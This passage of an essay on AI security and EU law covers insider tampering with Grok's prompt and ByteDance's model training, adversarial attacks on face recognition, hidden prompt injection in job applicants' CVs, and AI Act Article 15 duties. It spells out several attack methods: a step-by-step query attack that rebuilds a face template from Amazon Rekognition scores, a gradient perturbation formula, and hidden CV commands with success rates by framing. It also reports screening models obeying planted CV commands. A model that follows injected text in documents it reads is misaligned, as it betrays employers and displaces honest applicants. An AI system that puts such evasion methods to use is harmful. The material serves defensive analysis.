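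Searching the training data also has limits. Anand points out that a few hundred files are easy to miss in a huge and varied collection. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, 2026) reports a method that taught a model a secret by poisoning less than 0.005% of its training tokens. The secret never appeared in the training text, so a filter looking for it would find nothing.

Anthropic nevertheless thinks defenders have some advantage, because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect the data and the trained model. That advantage depends on having access to the data. The housing office can inspect its own 40,000 files, but it probably cannot see the data used to train the original general-purpose model.

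Vectra AI recommends focusing on who can write to the training data. For the office, this would mean limiting who can edit closed files, recording every change, and requiring the software company to list the source of each data set and model it uses. If one supplier later proved dishonest, the company could retrain the model without that supplier's data, and the office could recheck past decisions using both versions.

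## Insiders who altered AI systems at xAI and ByteDance

Limiting who can edit training data or prompts does little to prevent misuse by people who still have permission. The Finnish nurse's colleagues could do harm just by reading her file, but employees with wider access can change how an AI system behaves. In 2025, changes to a system prompt at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, altered a chatbot's public answers. In 2024, an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, interfered with model training.

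### Two changes to Grok's system prompt

Grok is xAI's chatbot. It has an account on Musk's social network X, where it replies in public to anyone who asks it something.

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. He said an employee had made it without asking anyone at the company for confirmation, thinking it would help. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". According to The Decoder, he also said the change was plainly out of line with the company's values, and xAI reversed it once users reported it.

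The second change came on 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time according to xAI, as quoted by Gizmodo. In a statement reproduced by IT-Online, xAI said an "unauthorised modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours that day, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about attacks on white farmers. In one example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, and Grok answered, then went on to discuss the farmers.

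xAI published its explanation the following evening. It admitted that someone had got round its existing review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, so that the public could comment on each change.

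The public still does not know who made the May change or why. xAI did not disclose who was responsible (Neowin, 2025) or what happened to the staff involved (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). The promised checks on employees suggest that an employee did it, but xAI's wording would also fit an outsider with a stolen password. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* mentions long-standing questions about whether Musk or his deputies have interfered with Grok's answers for political reasons, but those questions are not evidence about who made this change.

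The Decoder reported that Grok later produced responses that cast doubt on the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust, and that xAI had not clarified whether the May change was the cause.

People noticed the May change quickly because it was clumsy. If Grok's answers had included the farmers only when someone asked about South Africa, they might have passed for ordinary mistakes.

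### The intern at ByteDance

ByteDance dismissed the intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024. In October it confirmed that an intern had used malicious code to disrupt model training in its commercialisation technology team, according to Yicai's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*. TechNode (2024) reported that the company alleged he tampered with the code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources.

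According to online rumours, the losses were in the tens of millions of dollars. The headline of a news report by Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*, included a figure of $10 million. ByteDance called the rumours exaggerated and said its official projects and other business were unaffected, but it did not publish its own figure. It then sued Tian for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), which Insurance Journal noted was an unusually large claim against an intern. The claim is compatible with ByteDance's statement, since sabotage of one research project can waste a lot of computing and staff time. Still, a company has reason to play down such an incident in public and to emphasise its cost in court.

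The court of first instance awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected its claim for 8 million yuan in damages and its demand for a public apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板"AI教母"？* (2026) cites Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, as reporting that Tian also forfeited all his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals three years of his pay plus some of the company's legal costs, so the forfeited wages may already be included in that sum.

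Tian gave his account in a podcast that month. Several former colleagues then published a much longer one. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarises their account and warns that it presents one side's allegations.

| | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About ten days | March to the end of July 2024 |
| Actions | He stopped or stalled another intern's programs about five times. | He altered code and spoiled training on two projects. |
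| Motive | The other intern was taking colleagues' computing resources and stopping their programs, and the manager did nothing. | The first project used fewer than 100 processors, so there was little to compete for. |
| Support | His own account | Login records, files they say came from his directory, and named witnesses |

Both sides agree that Tian deliberately interfered with a colleague's work, but they dispute how long it lasted and how extensive it was. ByteDance's dates fall between the two accounts. 凤凰网科技 checked the public profiles of three named witnesses and found that two were joint first authors on one of the affected projects. That makes it likely they were there, but it does not authenticate the files. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new allegations when these reports appeared.

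Chinese media usually call the ByteDance case "poisoning", but nobody has reported that an altered model reached the public. The case harmed ByteDance and the colleagues who spent weeks looking for faults. At xAI, the altered answers reached readers directly.

### Why insiders are hard to detect

CodeWall's agent needed an unprotected endpoint to get into McKinsey's assistant, but an insider already has a working login. Defences at the edge of the network therefore do not stop them.

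Insiders also know what the organisation checks. Tian's former colleagues say he attended the meetings where the team discussed the training failures. If they are right about the sabotage, he could hear which explanations the team had ruled out and what it planned to test next. 字母榜's *田柯宇"投毒"疑云* (2026) compares this to a bank that has prepared for robbers and finds one on its staff.

A harmful change can also look like normal work. Staff routinely edit prompts and training code, and training across hundreds of processors often fails for innocent reasons. The ByteDance team had to consider faulty hardware, bad data and wrong settings before anyone suspected a colleague.

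Automatic alarms have the same base-rate problem as membership inference. Suppose a company's staff make 5,000 changes a year, two of them harmful. An alarm that catches both and wrongly flags 1% of the others will produce about 50 false alarms, so each warning has only about a 4% chance of being right. Reviewers who have dismissed dozens of false alarms may not look closely at the next warning.

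Insiders can copy a system as well as alter it. xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information. A federal judge dismissed the suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She found that xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI.

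### Malice, carelessness and orders from above

ByteDance describes Tian as a malicious insider. He says he fought violence with violence to protect quieter colleagues, and accepts that this was wrong. His motive may matter to a court, but it makes little difference to security because the same controls would have stopped him either way.

If Babuschkin's account is right, the xAI employee in February was careless. Someone who believes a change is an improvement may not try to hide it, which helps explain why users could read the instruction in the prompt. Carelessness can still do as much damage as malice. For example, a mistake by Together AI's coding agent exposed customers' prompts.

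An employee who follows a manager's orders is harder to classify. In July 2025, xAI itself changed Grok's prompt to tell it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. Like the February instruction, this told Grok to discount certain sources. If a manager had approved the February text, users would have received the same answers, but the change would not have broken xAI's rules.

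"Unauthorised" therefore describes the relationship between an employee and a company, and is a poor guide to whether users were misled. A slant that the operator itself ordered does not count as output manipulation. It becomes a question of company governance: who may approve a change, whether they have to record their reasons, and whether anyone can refuse. An approval rule binds junior staff much more than it binds an owner who can replace the approvers.

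Public bodies have less freedom to change their AI systems. The head of the housing office can approve a new prompt, but cannot lawfully approve one that lowers the scores of families with a disabled child. If the head ordered such a prompt anyway, the families would have a simpler case than if an official had changed it secretly, because the office itself would have discriminated against them.

### Safeguards against insiders

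The table applies five common safeguards to these cases. The ByteDance column assumes that the former colleagues' account is broadly right.

| Safeguard | Grok, February and May 2025 | ByteDance, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (people get only the access their work requires) | Would have stopped either change if the person had no need to edit the live prompt | Would have kept Tian off machines that belonged to other projects |
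| Approval by a second person | Would probably have stopped the February change; in May someone got round the review | Little help against changes made directly on a machine |
| Signed version history | Would have blocked both changes if the servers had refused prompts without a second signature | Could have exposed altered software when a training job started |
| Access logs | Should show xAI whose account made each change | Pointed to Tian, but only after months of faults |
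| Published prompts | Users found the February instruction by reading the prompt; xAI began publishing on GitHub only after May | No use, because nobody changed a prompt |

Least privilege reduces the number of people who could cause an incident. If *n* people can edit a prompt and each has a yearly chance *p* of making a harmful change, the chance of at least one such change in a year is *1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*. With a hypothetical *p* of 0.5%, that chance is 63% for 200 editors and 2.5% for five. If a second person must approve each change and misses one harmful change in ten, *p* falls to 0.05%, and the yearly chances fall to 9.5% and 0.25%.

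These calculations assume that nobody can skip the approval, but someone at xAI did. Digital signatures can make approval a technical requirement. The author and the approver each sign the new prompt with their own secret key, and the server refuses to run any prompt without valid signatures from two different people. Unlike the hash check that would have helped McKinsey, a signature also ties the approval to a particular person's key. An administrator who controls the server can still switch the check off, so someone else should keep the record of when it was on.

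The ByteDance team found a login record that helped end its search, but only after discovering altered software on one machine. 凤凰网科技 sensibly concludes that research teams sharing code and machines cannot rely on trust alone for permissions and audits. Tian says that the other intern had administrator rights and he did not. If so, the team may have given at least one intern more access than the job required.

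Publishing prompts is the only one of the five measures that helps much when managers order the change, because it lets outsiders object. It works only if the published prompts match the ones the system uses. After Grok produced antisemitic answers in July 2025, xAI blamed a prompt that included an instruction not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Willison reported that this line was missing from xAI's published prompt history. He recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt.

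Other large companies disclosed less, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind publishing no system prompts for their most advanced systems as of July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). The housing office would have a better excuse for secrecy than a general chatbot company, since dishonest applicants might learn from a full prompt which phrases raise a score. Instead of the full prompt, it could publish the criteria and let an outside auditor compare them with the prompt in use.

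### Users who can go elsewhere

Article 11 of the Charter and the similarly worded Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protect the freedom to receive information without interference by public authority. Because xAI is a private company, a Grok user would have to rely on a statute or argue that the state had a positive obligation to act. That argument is delicate, because a company that shapes a chatbot's answers can also claim freedom of expression, and a government with the power to correct those answers might be more dangerous than an employee who briefly slants them.

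Someone who distrusts Grok can also ask another chatbot or read a newspaper, and the law allows newspapers to be partisan. This seems a good answer for the May incident, because it lasted a few hours, the remarks were obviously out of place, and accurate information about South Africa was easy to find.

The answer is weaker for the February incident, because people leave a service only when they know something is wrong, and a user who asked Grok who spreads misinformation could have received a normal-looking reply with some sources missing. When a public office runs the assistant, there may be no alternative. An applicant who asks the housing office's chatbot whether she qualifies cannot take the question to another housing office. Article 11 also applies directly to the office when it implements EU law.

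Equality and dignity, which Articles 21 and 1 of the Charter protect, depend much less on the user's choices. Grok posts its replies in public, as Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025) describes. A Jewish person who has never used Grok can still be a target of its antisemitic posts, and the "white genocide" story falsely presents Black South Africans as perpetrators of genocide. Closing their own accounts would not stop other people from reading the replies. Germany and France punish Holocaust denial even though accurate history is available in any library, so their laws do not treat access to better sources as sufficient protection.

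A member of one of these groups would still struggle to bring a claim over a prompt change. ByteDance could sue its intern because it had a contract with him and login records. A reader of a Grok post has no such contract or records, and xAI has not identified the person who made the change.

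## Crafted inputs that fool face recognition and hiring systems

Evasion requires only an altered input that the model misjudges, such as a photo or a CV. Anyone allowed to submit inputs can try it, whereas the insiders at xAI and ByteDance had to change a prompt or a program.

### How tiny changes add up

A very simple face recognition system might take 1,000 measurements from a photo, multiply each by a weight and add up the results to get a match score:

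*s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀*

Every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and the system accepts any photo that scores at least 0.6. A stranger's photo scores 0.3. The stranger then adds 0.01 to each measurement with a positive weight and subtracts 0.01 from each one with a negative weight. Each change adds only 0.0005 to the score, but together they raise it by 0.5, to 0.8.

If the measurements are pixel brightnesses on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly anyone would notice the difference. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.016, because most of the increases and decreases cancel out. The attack works because every change moves the score in the same direction. If the attacker may change each input by at most *ε*, the score can move by up to *ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)*. This sum has one term for each input, and real photos have far more than 1,000 pixels.

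A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, since the effect of one pixel depends on the others. For very small changes, however, the network behaves almost like the simple sum, and its gradient supplies the weights. The attacker takes a small step in the helpful direction, recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats:

*x ← x + η · sign(∇s(x))*

Here *η* is the step size. An attacker who lacks the model's weights can compute the gradient on a public substitute model, and the altered photo may also fool the target.

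### From printed glasses to 100 queries

People who attack face recognition systems may want either to avoid being recognised, which *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) calls dodging, or to be taken for a particular other person, which it calls impersonation.

*Accessorize to a crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) showed that eyeglass frames printed with a computed pattern could stop a face recognition system from identifying the wearer or make it mistake the wearer for someone else. The researchers mostly attacked models whose workings they knew, but they also showed that similar techniques could work without that knowledge. In one test, a white man wearing the glasses passed as the actress Milla Jovovich with 87.87% accuracy, according to Boing Boing (2016). The team used about 40 photos of each person it imitated.

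Those results are a poor guide to current systems. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) describes how another well-known attack, a "master face" meant to match many people at once, turned out to work only on outdated systems.

Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) provide much stronger evidence in *Breaking High Confidence*. They attacked Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that compares two faces and returns a confidence score from 0 to 100. They assumed that the attacker knows nothing about the service's model and has no photo of the target, but can submit 100 faces and see how well each matches the target's stored photo.

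Their method relies on the way these systems represent faces. A model turns each face into a template, a list of numbers that works like a direction in space, and two faces are similar if their templates point in nearly the same direction. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker uses a public model to choose 100 faces whose templates *x₁, …, x₁₀₀* are nearly perpendicular to one another.
2. The attacker submits them and converts the confidence scores into similarities *s₁, …, s₁₀₀*. Each similarity shows roughly how far the target's template extends in one direction.
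3. Adding these up gives an estimate of the target's template, *ŷ = s₁x₁ + … + s₁₀₀x₁₀₀*, which the attacker corrects for differences between the two models.
4. Another model turns *ŷ* into a picture of a face, which the attacker submits.

The table shows how often the resulting picture passed as the target on a standard set of face photos. The earlier method also used 100 queries.

| Amazon's confidence threshold | Earlier method | Kim and colleagues |
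|---|---|---|
| 80 (the default) | 21.1% | 99.9% |
| 90 | 9.3% | 99.8% |
| 99 (which Amazon recommends for law enforcement) | 0.3% | 92.8% |

The team also attacked three open models, set to thresholds so strict that only about one in a million pairs of strangers would match by chance. The attack succeeded between 33% and 89% of the time. The false match rate that vendors and testers publish measures accidental matches, so it is of very little use in judging the risk of a deliberate attack.

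Kim and colleagues sent their pictures directly to Amazon's service. At an airport or in a banking app, the attacker would also have to get the picture past a camera and any check for a live person. One way is to inject prepared images or video into the app as though they came from the phone's camera. The 92.8% figure indicates what can happen after an injection succeeds, but doesn't measure how often one would. Hiding the confidence scores would block the outsider's version of the attack, but developers who can see the raw responses could still carry it out.

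### Reflections and morphed photos

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, did work through a camera, using a 19th-century stage illusion. They placed a pane of glass at 45 degrees between the camera and a face, with a tablet below it showing a second person's face. The glass reflected about 9% of the tablet's light, so the camera recorded a blend:

*captured image = 0.91 × first face + 0.09 × second face*

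Fitzsimmons and Czajka blended two faces using a tablet bright enough for the second face to affect recognition. They report high rates of impersonation against five open-source models. The blend also got past programs that look for masks, printed photos and screens.

However, the first face in these tests was a photo on a laptop screen, which spoof detectors should reject. The detectors accepted more than 93% of these photos as genuine even without the reflection. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how well the attack would work against a good detector. A guard would also notice the pane of glass, so an unattended kiosk is the more likely target.

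The same blending is a known problem in identity documents. A morphed photo combines two people's faces so that a system may match it to either person. If one gets a passport with that photo, the other may be able to travel on it. Some detectors search the photo for traces of editing, while others compare it with a trusted picture, such as one taken at the border. Passport offices can remove the easiest opportunity to submit a morph by taking the photo themselves.

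### Hidden text in CVs

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixel values can, so people who want to manipulate a language model usually add text. A job applicant can hide text in a CV by using white or one-point type, which a recruiter cannot see but the model still receives. If the hidden text contains commands, this is indirect prompt injection, the technique used in EchoLeak, but the aim is a better ranking rather than a data leak.

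Some job applicants hide text in their CVs to influence AI screening. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 CVs from the recruiting platform hireEZ for such text and flagged 2,030, about 1%. In the dataset covering the longer period, the share was between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. More than 90% of the hidden passages listed skills, invented experience or copied the job advertisement, rather than giving the AI instructions.

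Three sets of experiments tested whether hidden text helps anyone, which the study did not examine. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models rank ten equally qualified applicants, with one sentence added to one CV. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) hid text in real professional profiles and counted how often a model moved the person into a higher category, such as from "not a match" to "potential match". *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four newer open-weight models.

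| Experiment | Model | Effect without a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Baxi and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | The applicant rose about 4 places out of 10. |
| Baxi and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | The applicant rose 0.6 places with a sentence of praise and 2.4 with a command. |
| Mu and colleagues | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 91% of attacks succeeded. |
| Mu and colleagues | GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 21% of attacks succeeded. |
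| Roy and colleagues | Four open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Compliance with commands in the CV reached about 96%. |

The applicants in the hireEZ data seem to have picked a fairly weak method, hidden keywords, which worked less than a quarter of the time on most of the models that Mu and colleagues tested. On GPT-4o mini, false notices that the employer had relaxed the job requirements worked 97.5% of the time, compared with 6.6% for keywords. Zhang and colleagues suggest that keywords are popular because many hiring systems first sort CVs into fields and match skills automatically, and hidden keywords can influence that step before any model judges the applicant.

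Hidden text can also lead hiring models to put forward clearly unsuitable applicants. In Mu and colleagues' study, three reviewers with hiring experience all rejected the same 19 applicants. The models put forward 5.3% of them without an attack and 42.2% with one, though the sample was small.

### Separating, training and reviewing

The easiest defence is to warn the model and mark the applicant's text, as Microsoft does with outside text. Roy and colleagues, for example, marked CVs by replacing every space with a symbol. Such measures reduced compliance with hidden commands from about 96% to below 6%, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept following the commands when the team replaced the spaces. The team used a fixed set of attacks, and attackers who adapt to a defence usually do better.

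Barach (2026) reports in *ResumeShield* that separating the CV from the instructions stopped every attack, while filtering out suspicious text still let 16.7% succeed. The first result deserves little weight because Barach used a simulated screening model that looked for commands only outside the separated CV, so separation was bound to work.

Adversarial training changes the model itself. The developer adds attacked inputs with the correct answers to the training data, so that the model learns to get them right. In its standard form, it looks for weights *θ* that keep the loss low even when the attacker picks the worst change within a limit *ε*:

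*minimise over θ: the average of [ max ℓ(θ, x + δ, y), where every |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]*

Here *y* is the correct answer for the input *x*. In the simple face example, training might lead the model to ignore 500 of the less informative measurements. If the stranger's photo still had a starting score of 0.3, the attack would then raise the score only to 0.55, below the threshold. But those measurements may have helped the system recognise some genuine users, such as those photographed in poor light.

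Mu and colleagues measured a similar trade-off. They planted unrelated commands in 10,000 general texts and trained a model to point out the commands instead of obeying them. They also tried a one-sentence instruction in the prompt to reject anyone trying to cheat.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 46.2% |
| Rule in the prompt | 32.1% | 33.7% |
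| Training | 26.8% | 35.9% |
| Both | 16.0% | 26.8% |

When few applicants cheat, these defences may block many more honest applicants than manipulated CVs. Among 10,000 applicants, about 100 might have hidden text in their CVs. Using both defences would stop roughly 26 successful manipulations, but about 1,900 fewer honest applicants would get through. This is a rough estimate, because the figures come from different studies and some of those 1,900 may not have been suitable. Still, an employer who looked only at the first column of results would miss most of the harm.

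Face recognition systems may be able to resist attacks with a smaller trade-off. Kim and colleagues tried their attack on an open model trained to arrange its templates differently from most public models. The success rate was 0.13%, compared with 85% or more for two models of the same type. However, they used the same substitute model throughout, and an attacker with a closer substitute might succeed more often.

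Human review helps most when people can see what the model got wrong. The faces that Kim and colleagues generated looked unlike their targets, so a border guard comparing the two pictures would probably notice the difference. But a recruiter cannot see white text on a white page, and may review only the shortlist, which leaves out the people who lost their places. Even without an attack, the three reviewers in Mu and colleagues' study all agreed on whether an applicant was suitable in only 25 of 61 cases. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased recommendations from a language model changed reviewers' decisions.

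Software can help by comparing the text it extracts from a CV with the page as a person sees it. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a program that did this cost about 1.3 cents per CV, and 92.7% of its warnings were correct. They used a cheaper program for the full count, and 86.1% of its warnings were correct. At that rate, about 280 of the 2,030 flagged applicants had done nothing wrong. False alarms typically came from decorative text and from watermarks left by file converters. A recruiter should therefore look at a flagged CV before anyone rejects it.

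### The people who lose

An attack that wins someone a job, a payment or entry to a building often harms a person who had no part in it. If a thief opens a door by impersonating an employee, the log will record the employee as present. Police who trust the log may arrest the employee, which would threaten the right to liberty in Article 6 of the Charter. A prosecutor could mislead a court by stating that the system confuses only one pair of strangers in a million, because that figure does not cover deliberate attacks. The employee's best evidence would probably be the original camera image, so an operator that keeps only match scores could leave the employee without a defence.

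In hiring, as in the housing queue, an applicant who cheats pushes others down the list. If the employer interviews only the top five, a cheat who moves into that group takes the interview from the person who was fifth. Cheating can work even for applicants who are much less experienced than their competitors. When Baxi and colleagues mixed applicants with five and ten years of experience, adding a command to a less experienced applicant's CV raised that person by an average of 6.5 places on DeepSeek-V3.2.

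The applicant who drops to sixth place has little to contest. The GDPR lets people challenge significant decisions made solely by automated means, and the AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Act also provides for a right to a meaningful explanation. But the explanation she receives may be accurate, because the error is in a rival's file, which she has no general right to see.

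The employer can find the hidden text. In Roy and colleagues' tests, attacks reversed 93 decisions, and each time the model's stated reasons also contained a new error, such as counting a missing qualification as present. An auditor could compare those reasons with the visible CV, delete the hidden text and run the ranking again. The second run should present the CVs in the same order, because all four models chose the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second, so changing the order could by itself change the result.

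Defences can also lead to discrimination, which Article 21 prohibits. A stricter face-matching threshold rejects more genuine users, and if the system already recognises one ethnic group less reliably, its members will be rejected more often. An employer might also check some groups of applicants more closely than others. In one of Zhang and colleagues' datasets, 1.29% of applicants in Asia had hidden text, compared with 1.01% in North America. Almost 99% of applicants in both groups had none, and the researchers warn against using such differences to screen people.

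### Evading recognition to protect oneself

Some people have good reasons to fool face recognition. A protester who wears patterned glasses past a police camera makes the system fail against its operator's wishes, so in security terms the protester is the attacker. But the protester may be exercising the rights to private life, data protection and peaceful assembly in Articles 7, 8 and 12 of the Charter. If people expect the police to identify everyone at a demonstration, some will stay at home. A woman who has left a violent partner might also alter her photos before posting them so that he cannot find her with a face search.

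According to *Adversarial Camouflage*, most privacy research has focused on altering digital photos to fool face recognition. Physical methods such as printed masks and projected light often need special equipment or must be tailored to one person. Make-up is easier to obtain. Researchers have studied it mainly for impersonation, but it can also protect privacy.

The glasses that hide a protester would also hide a wanted criminal from a lawful search. Dodging can harm bystanders too, because some systems always return the closest faces in a database. If they miss the protester, they will return other people's names. A system that can return "no match" reduces this danger. Impersonation is much harder to justify as self-protection, because it attributes one person's actions to another specific person.

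Evasion is also unreliable protection. A pattern that fools one model may fail on another, and the wearer usually has no way to check whether it works. The police can also keep the footage and search it again years later with a better model.

A job applicant might claim self-protection too, especially one who lists real skills in hidden text because they expect a crude keyword filter to miss them otherwise. That claim is weaker than the protester's, because a ranking has a limited number of top places and someone else loses one, while a protester who avoids recognition does not make other protesters easier to identify. The applicant's advantage also disappears as the practice spreads. In Baxi and colleagues' experiments with equally qualified applicants on DeepSeek-V3.2, it was close to zero once about 80% of them had added the text.

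## The cybersecurity duty in the EU AI Act

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act lists data poisoning and evasion among the attacks that certain AI systems must withstand. The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts its name on it. The Act calls an organisation that uses the system a deployer. In the housing example, the software company is the provider and the office is the deployer. Neither has to comply yet, because the EU has postponed the duty until December 2027 at the earliest.

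### What Article 15(5) requires

The duty covers only high-risk AI systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. Others are high-risk because their provider intends them for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, public benefits, policing and justice.

A system that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk. Annex III excludes systems that only check whether people are who they claim to be, such as a door lock that compares an employee's face with one stored photo. General office assistants such as McKinsey's Lilli and Microsoft's Copilot are also not high-risk unless someone adapts them to a listed use.

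The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page has three parts. The first requires high-risk systems to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to change how a system is used, what it produces or how well it works. This part covers only such changes, so it does not cover an intruder who copies every record but leaves the system working as before.

The second part requires security that suits the circumstances and the risks, much as Article 32 of the GDPR does. The third names five threats that technical measures must address "where appropriate". Data extraction falls under one of them, "confidentiality attacks". The list is not exhaustive, because the text says only that the measures must "include" protection against these five.

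The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are turning the paragraph into detailed requirements. Their draft standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, defines the five threats more fully.

| Threat named in Article 15(5) | What the draft standard includes |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulated training data, and manipulated data that a system retrieves while it works |
| Model poisoning | Tampering with a model's parameters, design, training process or pre-trained components |
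| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs that make the system behave wrongly |
| Confidentiality attacks | Extracting or inferring training data, model parameters or system prompts |
| Model flaws | Weaknesses in a model's design, configuration or implementation that someone exploits |

These definitions cover the housing office's retrieval store and system prompt, which Article 15(5) doesn't mention. But the draft leaves ordinary ICT security to other standards, so it would not cover the open endpoints at McKinsey or a stolen administrator's password. A company that followed only prEN 18282 would probably miss the easiest ways for attackers to get in. Under Recital 76, providers should also take the underlying infrastructure into account.

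### Links between security and rights

Article 15 doesn't mention fundamental rights, but other provisions link it to them, starting with the one on risk management. Under the European Commission's *Article 9* text, a provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that its system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights, and reduce them until the remaining risk is "acceptable". This duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

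Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain users of credit-scoring and insurance systems. Recital 96 lists housing and social services among the public tasks covered. The assessment must cover the groups the system is likely to affect, the harm they could suffer and what the deployer plans to do if that harm occurs. Article 27 doesn't mention cyberattacks, but an office could hardly describe the risk to the woman who left a violent partner without considering the theft of her address.

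In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, Gill-Pedro (2025) argues that Article 27 sets a minimum that national authorities may exceed, while the duties on providers are fully harmonised. On that reading, a country could make every housing office examine the risk of tampering by its own staff, but could not impose its own security requirements on the software company's product.

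The Act also treats some violations of rights as serious incidents. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights;
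- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Article 73* text requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The report is due once the provider has established that the system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of it. The limit is ten days if someone dies and two days if the incident affects critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement. When the incident involves fundamental rights, the authority informs the public bodies that protect them, such as an equality body, but Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the people affected. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system and a way to hold providers accountable.

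### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law from 2024, sets security requirements for products with digital elements, from smart locks to office software. A high-risk AI system that meets them can also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, if the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the protection that Article 15 requires. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, added this existing rule to it as Article 42(3).

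For manufacturers using this route, Recital 77 states that the cybersecurity assessment should consider data poisoning, adversarial attacks and, "as relevant, risks to fundamental rights". This is meant to stop them from treating security purely as a matter of product quality.

A recital guides the interpretation of a law but creates no duty, and Article 42(3) doesn't repeat the recital's point about rights. Article 9 is a firmer basis for requiring providers to manage risks to rights. It still applies to a provider that complies with the Cyber Resilience Act, because that compliance satisfies only the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

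The housing office might not benefit from the Cyber Resilience Act, because the Act mainly covers products that companies place on the market. A system the office uses only through a website may count as a service instead.

### A separate duty for the most capable models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must test the models against attacks, reduce systemic risks, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* notes that the draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover these reports.

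This duty applies whatever users do with the model, but it covers only the model itself. If the software company built its system on such a model, Article 55 would require the model's developer to protect the original weights, but not the office's retrieval store or the version that the software company trained on 40,000 case files and runs on its own servers.

Punzi and colleagues describe a related problem in recruitment. A company that builds a high-risk system on another company's model is responsible for the system's compliance, but may not get the technical information it needs from that company. The Omnibus requires the two companies to have a written agreement on information and technical access, and breaches are subject to fines.

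### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The Omnibus attributes the delay of those rules to the late arrival of standards and national authorities. It did not change the text of Articles 9, 15, 55 or 73.

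| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 55, for the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Articles 9, 15 and 27, for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 9 and 15, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
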